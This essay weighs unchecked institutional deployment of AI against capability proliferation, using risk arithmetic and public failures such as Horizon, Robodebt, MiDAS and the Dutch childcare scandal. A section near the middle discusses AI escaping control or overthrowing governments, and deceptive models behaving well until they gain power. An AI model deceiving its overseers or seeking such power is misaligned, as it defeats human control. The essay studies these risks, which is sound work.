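# Is Unchecked Deployment of AI in Institutions a Greater Risk than the Spread of AI Itself?

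## What counts as deployment, proliferation and a correctness check

Courts, hospitals, government agencies and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft documents, read scans and help decide who gets a loan or a benefit. People who study the harms of AI disagree about where most of the danger lies. Some blame institutions for using AI systems without testing them against the standards of the field they enter, such as law, medicine or welfare administration. Others worry more about the spread of powerful AI itself, because a system that could help somebody attack a power grid or make a pathogen is dangerous however careful hospitals and courts are. A third view is that automation can damage an institution even when the machines make no mistakes.

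This disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what "deployment", "proliferation" and "risk" mean. Each term has several meanings in the debate, and a claim that is plausible under one can be plainly false under another.

### Capability, product and deployment

A capability is what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also includes in its definition how competently the system does it and under what conditions. The capability usually belongs to a model, a program that has learned from data how to turn inputs into outputs. A company makes a product by combining the model with other software, such as a chat window, a search tool or a filter that blocks certain requests. Deployment is the use of that product where its output affects real decisions or people.

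Suppose a company sells a legal research assistant. A lawyer uses it to prepare a motion and reads every case it cites before filing. A tenant facing eviction describes her situation to the same assistant and sends its answer to the court without checking it. The product and its capability are the same in both cases, but a mistake is more likely to reach the judge in the tenant's case. Deployment also doesn't require a public launch. An AI company that lets an unreleased model write the company's own code has deployed that model.

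In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly distinguish AI methods, the applications firms build with them, and the adoption of those applications. They argue that each advances at its own speed, and that benefits and risks come mainly from deployment rather than development. The distinction is useful to both sides of the dispute, but the claim about risk is one side's position. A thief who copies a model can do harm with it even if no institution has adopted it.

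### Two meanings of "proliferation"

Capability proliferation is the spread of powerful or dangerous AI capabilities to more actors. Narayanan and Kapoor mention two ways it can happen suddenly. A developer may release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, or somebody may steal the parameters of a model its developer meant to keep private. Nonproliferation is policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for instance through export controls, licences or a ban on open-weight releases.

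"Proliferation" can also mean the spread of automation, the growing share of an institution's or a society's work that machines do, whether or not they do it well. Automation can spread a long way without advanced capability. Narayanan and Kapoor, with colleagues, listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as criminal risk scores and predictions of child maltreatment. Most of them used decades-old statistics, mainly regression. Capability can also spread before automation does, as when an open-weight release gives thousands of people a model before any office has changed its procedures.

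Unchecked deployment and proliferation therefore need different remedies. Export controls on chips don't address errors in a regression model used by a child welfare office, nor would testing that model address the theft of another model's parameters.

### What a correctness check has to establish

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass before they can practise. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is weak evidence that the model could do a lawyer's work, because the exam emphasizes knowledge of the law, which language models are good at retrieving, over the skills of practice. Preparing a court filing, for example, means choosing a strategy, and reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure.

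Models have improved enormously since then, but they still often fail to complete whole pieces of legal work. According to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), the best accuracy on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning questions, rose from roughly 64% in early 2023 to 89% in October 2026. On complete legal tasks, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, lists an OpenAI legal model from November 2026 that met 94.4% of the individual criteria but fully passed only 20.8% of the tasks. These two figures are compatible, since a model that met each of 27 independent requirements 94.4% of the time would meet all 27 in about 21% of attempts. Which figure matters depends on whether a lawyer will find and fix what the model missed.

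A domain-specific correctness check tests a system on the cases and in the conditions it will meet, and judges its answers by the field's own standard. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes close to applying such a standard. Practising attorneys wrote 413 research questions with model answers and lists of required elements, and the graders counted a response as correct only if it contained every element and its citations checked out. Thirteen models earned between 68% and 86% of the available partial credit, but their share of fully correct answers ranged from 12.6% to 42.9%. By 5 November 2026, the best model on Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) leaderboard had reached 55.77%.

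Even so, this is a check on legal research in general. It covers American law and questions with objective answers, and leaves out negotiation, client counselling and most drafting choices. It is also of little use for judging the tenant's situation. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, point out that models in legal benchmarks receive facts that a legal expert has already sorted and stripped of irrelevant detail. People without lawyers bury the important fact in the middle of a long story, or omit it. Lou and Shin think benchmark scores may be a reasonable guide when a lawyer operates the system, but that nobody has established what the scores imply when no lawyer does.

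People evaluate an AI system to predict how it will behave after the evaluation, so a test is only as useful as its predictions about the deployment in question (Burden, 2024, *Evaluating AI Evaluation*). Domain validation is the whole process of using correctness checks to gather evidence that a system is fit for one particular use. That evidence does not automatically apply to other uses. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) calls for the same kind of evidence for any inference from an AI system's output, and distinguishes competence at a defined task from general suitability for a job.

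Engineers also separate verification from validation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes verification as "did I build the system right?" and validation as "did I build the right system?" A benefits agency's specification might require software to stop a payment whenever a claimant misses a deadline, although the law excuses claimants who had a good reason. Software that follows this specification passes verification but fails validation, because the specification omits the legal exception. A benchmark score cannot show whether the software passes either check, because it measures performance on a fixed set of tasks that somebody chose without this agency's specification or claimants in mind.

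A correctness check needs a standard for right answers, and sometimes a field has only a rough one. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, gives the example of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The diagnosis depends partly on whether plasma cells make up at least 10% of the cells in a bone marrow sample, and experienced haematologists classify borderline cells differently. A system that matches one laboratory's labels 94% of the time has therefore shown only that it usually agrees with that laboratory. The problem is milder in law. When Drozdov and colleagues had three attorneys grade the same answers, agreement on individual criteria was about 83%. Checks in such fields are still worth running, but whoever runs them should record whose judgment counts as correct and how often other experts would disagree.

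Two other safeguards often come up in the dispute, but neither tests whether a system is correct. In an ethics review, people outside a project examine its possible harms before it goes ahead. In a mitigation plan, an institution commits to detecting when a system fails, stopping it, switching to another way of working, correcting the errors and compensating the people they hurt.

### Four meanings of "central risk"

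The "central risk" of AI can mean the most frequent harm, the harm with the largest expected size (probability times severity), the worst possible harm, or the harm most worth acting on, given what action would require and how much it would achieve.

Two invented harms show how these can differ. Clerical errors cost 10,000 people £500 each every year, for a total of £5 million. A disaster that would cost £20 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, so its expected cost is £20 million a year. The clerical errors are more frequent, while the disaster is worse and has the higher expected cost. Suppose £1 million a year would pay for checks that halve the clerical errors, saving £2.5 million, while the same money spent on the disaster would cut its probability by only one hundredth, saving an expected £200,000. On those numbers, the clerical errors are more worth acting on, even though the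 disaster's expected cost is four times as high.

The ranking also depends heavily on the estimated probability of disaster. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, the expected cost of disaster falls to £2 million, which is less than the cost of the clerical errors. An error of that size would be unremarkable in an estimate for AI catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such probabilities have no solid basis, because there is no record of similar past events, as there is for car accidents, and no precise model, as there is for poker. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should not base decisions on these calculations. That conclusion seems too quick, since a government that funds one safeguard instead of another has made a comparison even if it wrote no numbers down. But their argument is a good reason to distrust any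 ranking that depends on a single estimate.

### A formula for expected loss

For harms that come from errors in deployed systems, the arithmetic is more tractable. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, break the expected loss from one automated decision into three factors:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure and level of automation) × expected severity

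P(failure) is the chance that the system gets the decision wrong. The middle factor is the chance that the error then hurts someone. Under their assumptions, Srivastava and Sah equate this with the chance that the institution acts on the faulty output before anyone stops it. They score automation from 0 to 1 on each of three criteria: who makes the decision, how hard it is for staff to override the system, and how slowly staff notice a failure. They use the highest score as the level of automation, reasoning that one weak point is enough to let an error through. Expected severity is the average loss when harm occurs.

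A hypothetical benefits agency automates 200,000 decisions a year. The system gets 2% of them, or 4,000, wrong. Staff miss 90% of these errors, so 3,600 reach claimants, and each costs the claimant £1,500. The expected loss is £27 per decision, or £5.4 million a year.

Suppose the agency then tests the system on its own past cases and fixes enough faults to cut the error rate to 1%. It also gives staff time to review decisions, and they now miss only half of the remaining errors. The loss falls to £1.5 million. If nine more agencies of the same size adopt the system, every total rises tenfold.

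| Use of the system | Decisions a year | Wrong | Errors uncaught | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agency, no checks | 200,000 | 2% | 90% | £5.4 million |
| One agency, with checks | 200,000 | 1% | 50% | £1.5 million |
| Ten agencies, no checks | 2,000,000 | 2% | 90% | £54 million |
| Ten agencies, with checks | 2,000,000 | 1% | 50% | £15 million |

More deployments multiply the total loss, while checks reduce the first two factors. In this example, checks cut the loss per decision by a factor of 3.6, so total losses exceed those of a single unchecked agency once the volume of automated decisions has grown more than 3.6 times. Two people reading the same table can therefore disagree, one seeing a great success for testing in the loss per decision and the other seeing a growing problem in the national total.

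The first factor can also shrink without any institution testing anything. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court cases in which a filing contained material invented by AI. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he logged 462 such cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. The database includes only the cases he found, and made-up citations are unusually easy to spot. Still, some of what looks like a failure of institutional checking is a defect that developers can fix.

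The formula assumes that the failure rate does not change with the level of automation. Srivastava and Sah concede that this may not hold, and that heavy automation may itself have discouraged testing at Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. The first two factors can also be linked through the people who review the output. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and Gitau expects it to be strong where staff are short of time and the system has passed an official validation. If testing brought the benefits agency's error rate down to 1% but its staff then stopped looking for errors, the loss would be £3 million, compared with £2.7 million if they had stayed as alert as before. Srivastava and Sah do not measure how large such effects are in practice, and the failure rates in their own worked example,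 a lender that automates credit decisions, are also illustrative.

The other assumption, that harm requires failure, matters more for the dispute. If P(failure) is zero, the formula gives an expected loss of zero. It therefore leaves out the fraudster who gets a persuasive email from a model, because the model did what he asked. It also leaves out the office whose staff forget how to judge a claim because the software does it so well. Bengio and colleagues list malfunction, malicious use and systemic risk separately in their glossary, and only malfunction fits the formula. The agency's £5.4 million covers only its own system's mistakes. Comparing it with the danger of misuse would require a separate estimate of how much more harm people could do with a capability than they could already do without it.

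## The argument that unchecked deployment is the central risk

People who see unchecked deployment as the central risk rarely set out the whole argument in one place. Assembled from several works, it has five steps:

1. A capability affects people only when somebody uses it.
2. Whether an output is right, or harmful, depends on circumstances that the developer cannot foresee.
3. Institutions often adopt systems without evidence that they work there.
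4. An institution's authority turns a wrong output into a penalty, a denial or a conviction, and software repeats the error at scale.
5. The place to act is therefore the point of use.

No single author holds all five premises. Narayanan and Kapoor, in a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, argue that harm comes through use, that what is harmful depends on context, and that policy should concentrate on use. But they also think that institutions making high-stakes decisions are already fairly cautious. The claims about careless adoption and institutional authority come mostly from *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) and *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023). These groups overlap, since Narayanan also co-wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, and he, Kapoor, Wang and Raji all co-wrote a later working paper (Liu, Raji and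 colleagues, 2025). Still, the earlier works were written for different purposes, and the premises don't fit together perfectly.

### Harm comes through use

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's environment. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that AI's power has to increase as a result. A model that can plan a bank transfer has no power over anyone's money until somebody gives it access to an account. In a podcast interview quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025), Narayanan said that power depends on the environment as well as the system, and that people control the environment. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that a long causal chain separates a gain in capability from its effects on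 society, so people can intervene at many points.

How much this premise supports the conclusion depends on what counts as deployment. If deployment includes every use that affects people, a fraudster who runs a stolen model on his own computer has deployed it. The premise is then almost true by definition, but nobody can make the fraudster test his system first. If only use by institutions counts, testing at the point of use makes sense, but capabilities can plainly hurt people in other ways.

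Narayanan and Kapoor use the broad sense and put the defences against misuse near the potential victims. Their example is phishing, in which an attacker tricks an employee into giving up a password. The attacker collects personal details from social media, picks targets, has a model write the messages and then uses the stolen passwords. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot detect whether it is for marketing or fraud, because the other steps happen elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rely on email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which already work against human fraudsters. This policy is coherent, but it differs from checking systems before institutions deploy them.

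### What the developer cannot know

Context affects accuracy as well as misuse. Wang and colleagues give the example of the Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Its developers had data on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions, but in some places that use the tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data. If nothing else differed, a score that corresponds to a 20% risk in the original data would correspond to a risk of roughly 2% in such a place. A court that kept the original threshold would detain many people it had no good reason to hold.

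The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) similarly argues that some faults in general-purpose AI appear only in realistic use, so even an informative evaluation of a model may not show that a product works.

However, developers can foresee more problems than the premise suggests, and who should check for a problem depends on who can see it. According to a news investigation cited by Raji and colleagues, Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches in one year. The developer could have anticipated that and made the software reject poor images. But a court can compare a risk score with its own records more easily than a distant vendor can.

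### Systems that do not work

Raji and colleagues think much of the debate over AI ethics skips the basic question of whether the product works. Critics who worry about manipulation or opacity often assume that it does. Somebody has to weigh a working product's side effects against its benefits, but a product that doesn't work has few benefits to consider.

They started from a database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies compiled by journalism professionals, and kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had reportedly caused harm. They then sorted the failures into four classes.

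| Class of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | The available data cannot support the prediction | Inferring criminality from a face |
| Engineering failure | Developers design or build the system badly, or omit safety features | Idaho set disability assistance limits from records so faulty that it had to discard two-thirds of them |
| Failure after deployment | Conditions, attackers or users differ from what the developers planned for | Police search for a suspect with an unsuitable photograph |
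| Communication failure | The seller overstates or misdescribes what the product does | A company sells "AI" bookkeeping that accountants mostly do by hand |

A test on local cases might catch a bad formula, but no amount of testing will make an impossible task possible.

The 283 cases can't be used to estimate how often deployed systems fail, because Raji and colleagues selected them for failure. A failure also doesn't prove that nobody looked for evidence beforehand. The lack of evidence is fairly clear in the case of Britain's Home Office, which began cancelling students' visas on the basis of voice recognition results that it lacked the expertise to validate. But New York's transit authority did run a pilot of facial recognition, and went ahead despite a reported error rate of 100%. A requirement to test would have changed nothing there unless somebody also had the power to stop the project.

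The sample is also old. In one example, a Google search model presented advice on what not to do during a seizure as advice on what to do. Newer models make that kind of mistake much less often, but they don't fix Idaho's records or give anyone a way to appeal.

### Predictions about people

*Against Predictive Optimization* is the source of Narayanan and Kapoor's list of about 50 systems that make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour. Wang and colleagues compiled it from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studied eight of the systems closely, including tools for pretrial release, child welfare, hiring and lending. They identify seven recurring flaws:

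- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Setting a higher bail because a defendant looks risky can itself make reoffending more likely.
- The system predicts a stand-in for what matters. Optum's ImpactPro predicted patients' healthcare costs in place of their needs, although people with poor access to care may need far more than they spend.
- The training data don't match the people whom the system will judge. A lender knows who repaid only among those to whom it lent.
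- Individual futures are hard to predict. COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, had 137 features to draw on, but a linear model with two did nearly as well.
- If two groups reoffend at different rates, a calibrated score cannot give both the same rate of false alarms.
- A proper appeals process uses up much of the money that automation saves.
- People adapt to the score. One proposed formula for allocating kidneys would have given patients a reason to neglect their own, because losing them younger improved the chance of a transplant.

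Wang and colleagues found some evidence of every flaw in all eight applications. In the February 2023 draft, however, the evidence is only partial or circumstantial for 34 of the 56 pairings of flaw and application. They attribute this partly to companies' secrecy. They concluded that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers and the institutions using them should have to justify them before going ahead. At present, they say, civil society has to prove harm repeatedly. In the abstract of the published version, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) make the slightly milder claim that the problems cause predictive optimization "to fail on its own terms".

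One counterargument comes from Kleinberg and colleagues, who think that many policy decisions need only a good prediction, just as deciding whether to carry an umbrella requires only a forecast of rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no policy problem like this, since the best intervention always depended partly on its effects. They also discuss Johnson and Zhang's objection that the bureaucratic rules these systems replace are crude and rarely tested. This objection seems to me harder to answer, because a risk score that falls short of its advertising may still do no worse than a tired judge or an arbitrary income threshold.

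The flaws also mean that validation would have to cover the decision as well as the prediction. A score might accurately predict rearrest in a county's own cases but still measure where police make arrests more than who commits crimes. For some decisions, Wang and colleagues would replace individual prediction with simple eligibility categories or a lottery among qualified applicants.

### Authority and scale

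Wang and colleagues ask for more justification when a decision is severe, when it imposes a burden and when the person has no alternative. A job applicant rejected by one employer can try another with different criteria, but a defendant cannot choose a different court. The applicant's options can also narrow if many employers buy the same software.

Authority also makes errors harder to correct. Raji and colleagues treat a missing appeals process as a missing safety feature. Idaho had people reviewing appeals, but they thought they lacked both the authority and the expertise to question the formula's results. In Michigan, software falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. One of them went bankrupt and waited two years for the state to clear him.

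A good appeals process costs money. Suppose an agency saves £10 on each of the 200,000 decisions it automates every year, or £2 million in total. If a tenth of the people affected appeal and each review costs £60, the agency spends £1.2 million of that saving on appeals. It therefore has a financial reason to make appealing difficult, which discourages the people who could show that the system is failing.

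### Acting at the point of use

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to control AI through audits, monitoring, automatic shutdown when a system crosses a safety threshold, and limits on what it can access. They think having a person approve every output is not enough, because it tends to become a rubber stamp or lose out to a faster and less safe competitor. They want regulators to work sector by sector, and point to self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and succeeded while Cruise and Uber had worse safety records and failed. Four companies, counting Tesla, are a small sample. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that social media went differently, partly because it is hard to trace a harm to a recommendation algorithm. Harm may be similarly hard to trace when a benefits claimant never learns why she was refused.

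Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear power is a better analogy for AI accidents than the more common comparison with nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build the weapons, but there was no equivalent race in power generation, where the effects of poor safety were local and provoked a strong backlash. By the same reasoning, a country that lets its hospitals deploy bad software mostly hurts its own patients, so it has a reason to regulate. The analogy doesn't cover misuse, and their essay excludes military AI. Even for accidents the analogy is imperfect, since fallout from Chernobyl crossed borders.

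Raji and colleagues put more of the responsibility on sellers. They argue that consumer protection, warranty and product liability law could already apply to many defective AI products, although as of 2022 no product liability verdict had been based on defective software. A hospital often cannot inspect the model it buys, so intervening only where AI is used would leave the hospital responsible for faults it cannot find.

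None of this shows that unchecked deployment is the largest risk. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, concentrated power and mass surveillance matter far more than the catastrophic risks they discuss. Those harms can come from systems that work as their owners want.

### Does caution already slow adoption?

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that safety concerns already greatly slow the adoption of AI in consequential tasks. This is in tension with the claim that institutions often adopt systems without evidence.

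The two claims are partly about different things, the age of a method and whether anyone has checked it. Narayanan and Kapoor infer caution from the age of the statistics in use, but an agency can be decades behind the research and still buy a regression model that nobody has tested on its cases. It is also unclear how much of the delay comes from caution, because even a reckless institution has little reason to pay for a complex model if it is only slightly more accurate. Wang and colleagues report that FICO, the credit-scoring company, chose simpler models that were easier to interpret after finding that complex ones did only slightly better.

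Narayanan and Kapoor use the poor performance of Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to explain why complex models spread slowly in medicine. But the tool is also evidence of unchecked deployment. Hundreds of American hospitals deployed it, and Epic stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version only after an outside study and a series of news reports.

Advanced AI can also enter an institution without a formal decision to adopt it. The invented citations in Charlotin's database reached judges because lawyers and litigants used chatbots, whatever the courts' policies were. So the premise about careless adoption is strongest for simple systems that agencies buy and for general-purpose tools that individuals start using on their own. It is weaker where a regulator requires evidence first, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for many medical devices.

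### Harm before anyone deploys the system

Capabilities would not affect people only through use if a system could do serious harm during training or testing. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and pioneered training models on human feedback, takes this possibility seriously in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview. He argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that leave humans very little chance of controlling it. Without a slowdown, he sees a one in three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Tests by hospitals and courts would not prevent harm that a system does before it reaches them.

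In 2022 Raji and colleagues called fears of losing control of AI "extremely premature", reasoning that AI has to work before it can work too well. That was reasonable given the products they studied, but it hardly applies to today's most capable models, because the failure of an agency's fraud detector isn't evidence of what a frontier model can do.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent, is a speculative risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because more observation won't reveal whether it will happen. But a speculative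 risk can still deserve precautions, particularly if the disaster might happen before the research is finished.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reply that systems must prove reliable in less important tasks first. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would be shut down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. A deceptive system might behave well until it had more power, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. They regard deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can detect it by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems.

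In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor said that their focus on deployment would hold even if AI began to improve itself. Narayanan has since added a condition to the wider theory, which he defends in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

The other premises raise a further difficulty for the reply about earning trust. Good behaviour on small tasks is useful evidence only if it predicts behaviour on large ones, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt for much the same reason that exam scores predict professional work. Gradual promotion also requires institutions to wait for the evidence and act on it. Raji and colleagues say that institutions fail to do so, and the more often they fail, the less gradual promotion protects against a dangerous system.

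## Automated systems that failed in public institutions

The claim that institutions adopt systems without evidence that they work, and then fail to act on the errors, is easiest to examine where an inquiry, auditor or court has established what happened. Four such cases come from Britain, Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands. In each, a public body relied on software when deciding who owed money or had committed fraud. Most of the damage predates ChatGPT, so the cases also show that a system can do harm without being advanced.

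### Horizon

Post Office branches in Britain have kept their accounts on the Horizon system since about 1999. Postmasters run most of the branches under contract. Horizon used a branch's transactions to calculate how much cash it should hold. If the postmaster counted less, the Post Office treated the difference as a real loss and demanded the money.

The Horizon software sometimes showed losses that had not occurred. In 2015, a postmaster at Dalmellington in Scotland tried to record a delivery of £8,000 and pressed Enter again when the screen didn't respond. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, so the branch appeared to be missing £24,000.

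The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that the Post Office used Horizon data to prosecute people in England and Wales from 2000 until the autumn of 2013. The Post Office told courts, expressly or by implication, that the data were wholly reliable. Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office held thousands more liable for losses that had never occurred. Some of these people went to prison or became bankrupt. By mid-2025 the compensation schemes had about 10,000 eligible claimants and had paid out more than £1 billion.

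Correction took two decades. About 555 claimants sued the Post Office and won the decisive judgments in 2019, and Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions only in 2024. According to the inquiry's report, as quoted in The Post Office Project's *Inquiry Report 1* (2025), a significant percentage of the postmasters who died after the inquiry began had not received full redress.

An ordinary test before launch might well have missed the bugs because they were intermittent. If a bug created a false shortfall in one of every 10,000 monthly branch accounts, testers who examined 1,000 accounts would have a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. But a network of 12,000 branches would produce about 14 false shortfalls a year. If 14 postmasters a year actually stole money, half of the shortfalls that reached investigators would be false, even though almost every account was correct.

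The Post Office therefore needed a check on each individual accusation. Before demanding money, it could have reconstructed the disputed transactions from records outside Horizon, such as those of banks and cash depots. The courts were a poor substitute because English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the evidence. By the inquiry's rough estimate, courts acquitted only 7.5% of the people prosecuted.

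### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme had a much simpler fault, which a small test would have revealed. Australians on unemployment benefit report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight depends on what they earned. The tax office supplied the government with earnings for the whole year. Robodebt divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for every fortnight. If that was more than the person had reported while on benefit, the difference became the basis for a debt.

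The calculation works only for people with steady earnings. Suppose, under simplified rules, that unemployment benefit is A$550 a fortnight. A recipient can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. Anna earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, a total of A$26,000, and claims no benefit. She then loses her job and claims benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no earnings. She receives A$7,150 and owes nothing.

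Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. On that income, her benefit would have fallen by half of A$900, or A$450. The scheme therefore calculates that she received A$450 too much in each of 13 fortnights, and bills her A$5,850.

Ben and Carl show why adjusting the formula could not fix this. Both claim benefit for the same 13 fortnights as Anna and hide their earnings from those fortnights. Ben earns A$1,000 a fortnight all year, while Carl earns A$1,000 a fortnight when he is on benefit and nothing for the rest of the year.

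| Person | Annual earnings | Fortnightly earnings while on benefit | True debt | Debt by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, who reported honestly | A$26,000 | A$0 | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| Ben, who hid steady earnings | A$26,000 | A$1,000 | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |
| Carl, who hid earnings and then had none | A$13,000 | A$1,000 | A$5,850 | A$2,600 |

Anna and Ben have the same annual total, so somebody has to look at their payslips to tell them apart. Averaging also misses more than half of what Carl owes. The error affects people like Anna most because people usually claim unemployment benefit after losing work, so honest claimants tend to earn less than their annual average while they claim.

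In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the scheme's data for the official inquiry, identifies this as a key flaw. In the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy, he adds that averaging is particularly unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. A student who works through the summer and studies for the rest of the year is in a similar position to Anna.

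The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That averages about A$4,000 each. Because the scheme covered payments as far back as 2010–11, some people had to find years-old payslips to prove they owed nothing. The government later refunded the money it had collected and paid A$112 million in compensation under a court settlement. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) delivered its report, with 57 recommendations, eight years after the scheme began.

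Officials could have exposed the fault by recalculating the debts in a few dozen closed files with payslips, once from the payslips and once by averaging. They would also have needed legal advice about the method, because the scheme's use of averaging was unlawful as well as inaccurate, as the Royal Commission concluded.

### MiDAS

Michigan seems to have made a similar mistake on a shorter timescale. It used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to decide who qualified for unemployment benefits and who had obtained them by fraud. According to the plaintiffs in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal lawsuit, the software spread a worker's earnings for a quarter evenly across the weeks of that quarter. Someone who worked for the first six weeks and claimed benefits for the next seven would then appear to have hidden income. MiDAS also generated a questionnaire, and a claimant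 who didn't answer in time could receive a finding of fraud by default. The penalty was up to four times the overpayment, on top of repayment, so a person accused of fraudulently obtaining $2,000 could owe $10,000.

The published error rates differ widely, mostly because they describe different groups of cases:

- The state auditor reported in February 2016 that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).
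- Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that a state review of some of them found 93% to be wrong.
- The agency's own *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) put the share of reversals at 47.5% among the cases it had reviewed that year, from a group of about 28,000.

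People who appeal may be more likely to be innocent than those who don't, so the auditor's figure doesn't describe all the accusations. But many innocent people never appealed. Open Minds reports that the auditor found the agency had failed to notify people properly in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. If at least 20,000 of the 53,633 accusations were false, the error rate was at least 37%, which is very high for accusations of fraud.

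The errors would also have been easy to discover, since at a 37% error rate, a random sample of 50 accusations would contain about 18 false ones. Reviewers would have needed weekly payroll records, or they might just have repeated the software's arithmetic. Instead, the agency relied on the automated findings for almost two years. In autumn 2015 it announced that staff would start double-checking them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). It was still reviewing old cases in 2017, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement with claimants in 2022.

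### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case is the only one of the four in which a learning algorithm played a prominent part, but the algorithm was not the main cause of the financial ruin. Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the Tax Administration later checks what they were entitled to. From 2013 it used a model trained on earlier cases to score applications for the risk of error, and officials then examined those with high scores. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the Tax Administration had used nationality as an indicator of risk, which was unlawful and discriminatory.

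The consequences of selection depended on a harsh reading of the law. If parents couldn't show that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, officials reclaimed the entire benefit for the year. A family that had received €10,000 and left €300 of its own share unpaid could owe the whole €10,000. Officials also refused ordinary payment plans to many parents they had labelled grossly negligent or dishonest.

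The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court for such disputes, accepted this reading for years before abandoning it in October 2019. A parliamentary committee published its findings as *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000, or more than €1.2 billion in total.

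Comparing how often the model selected Dutch and foreign applicants with similar files would have exposed the discrimination. It would not have exposed the problem with the reclaim rule, because staff who demanded the full €10,000 were applying the law as the courts then interpreted it. Somebody had to ask whether the demand was proportionate, which is closer to an ethics or legal review than to a test of the model. Officials also found some of the worst-treated families by investigating childminding agencies, without using the model. The scandal is therefore strong evidence that unchecked power over claimants is dangerous, but weaker evidence against algorithms than its reputation suggests.

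### Simple software and ignored warnings

None of these systems was powerful in the sense that worries people who want to restrict advanced AI. Horizon was accounting software, Robodebt's central operation was division by 26, and MiDAS applied rules to payroll data. A system clearly doesn't need advanced capabilities to ruin thousands of people, but we can't infer from these cases how much damage a much more capable one could do.

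In at least three of the cases, somebody had already found the problem, which also counts against the simple argument that testing is enough to prevent such failures.

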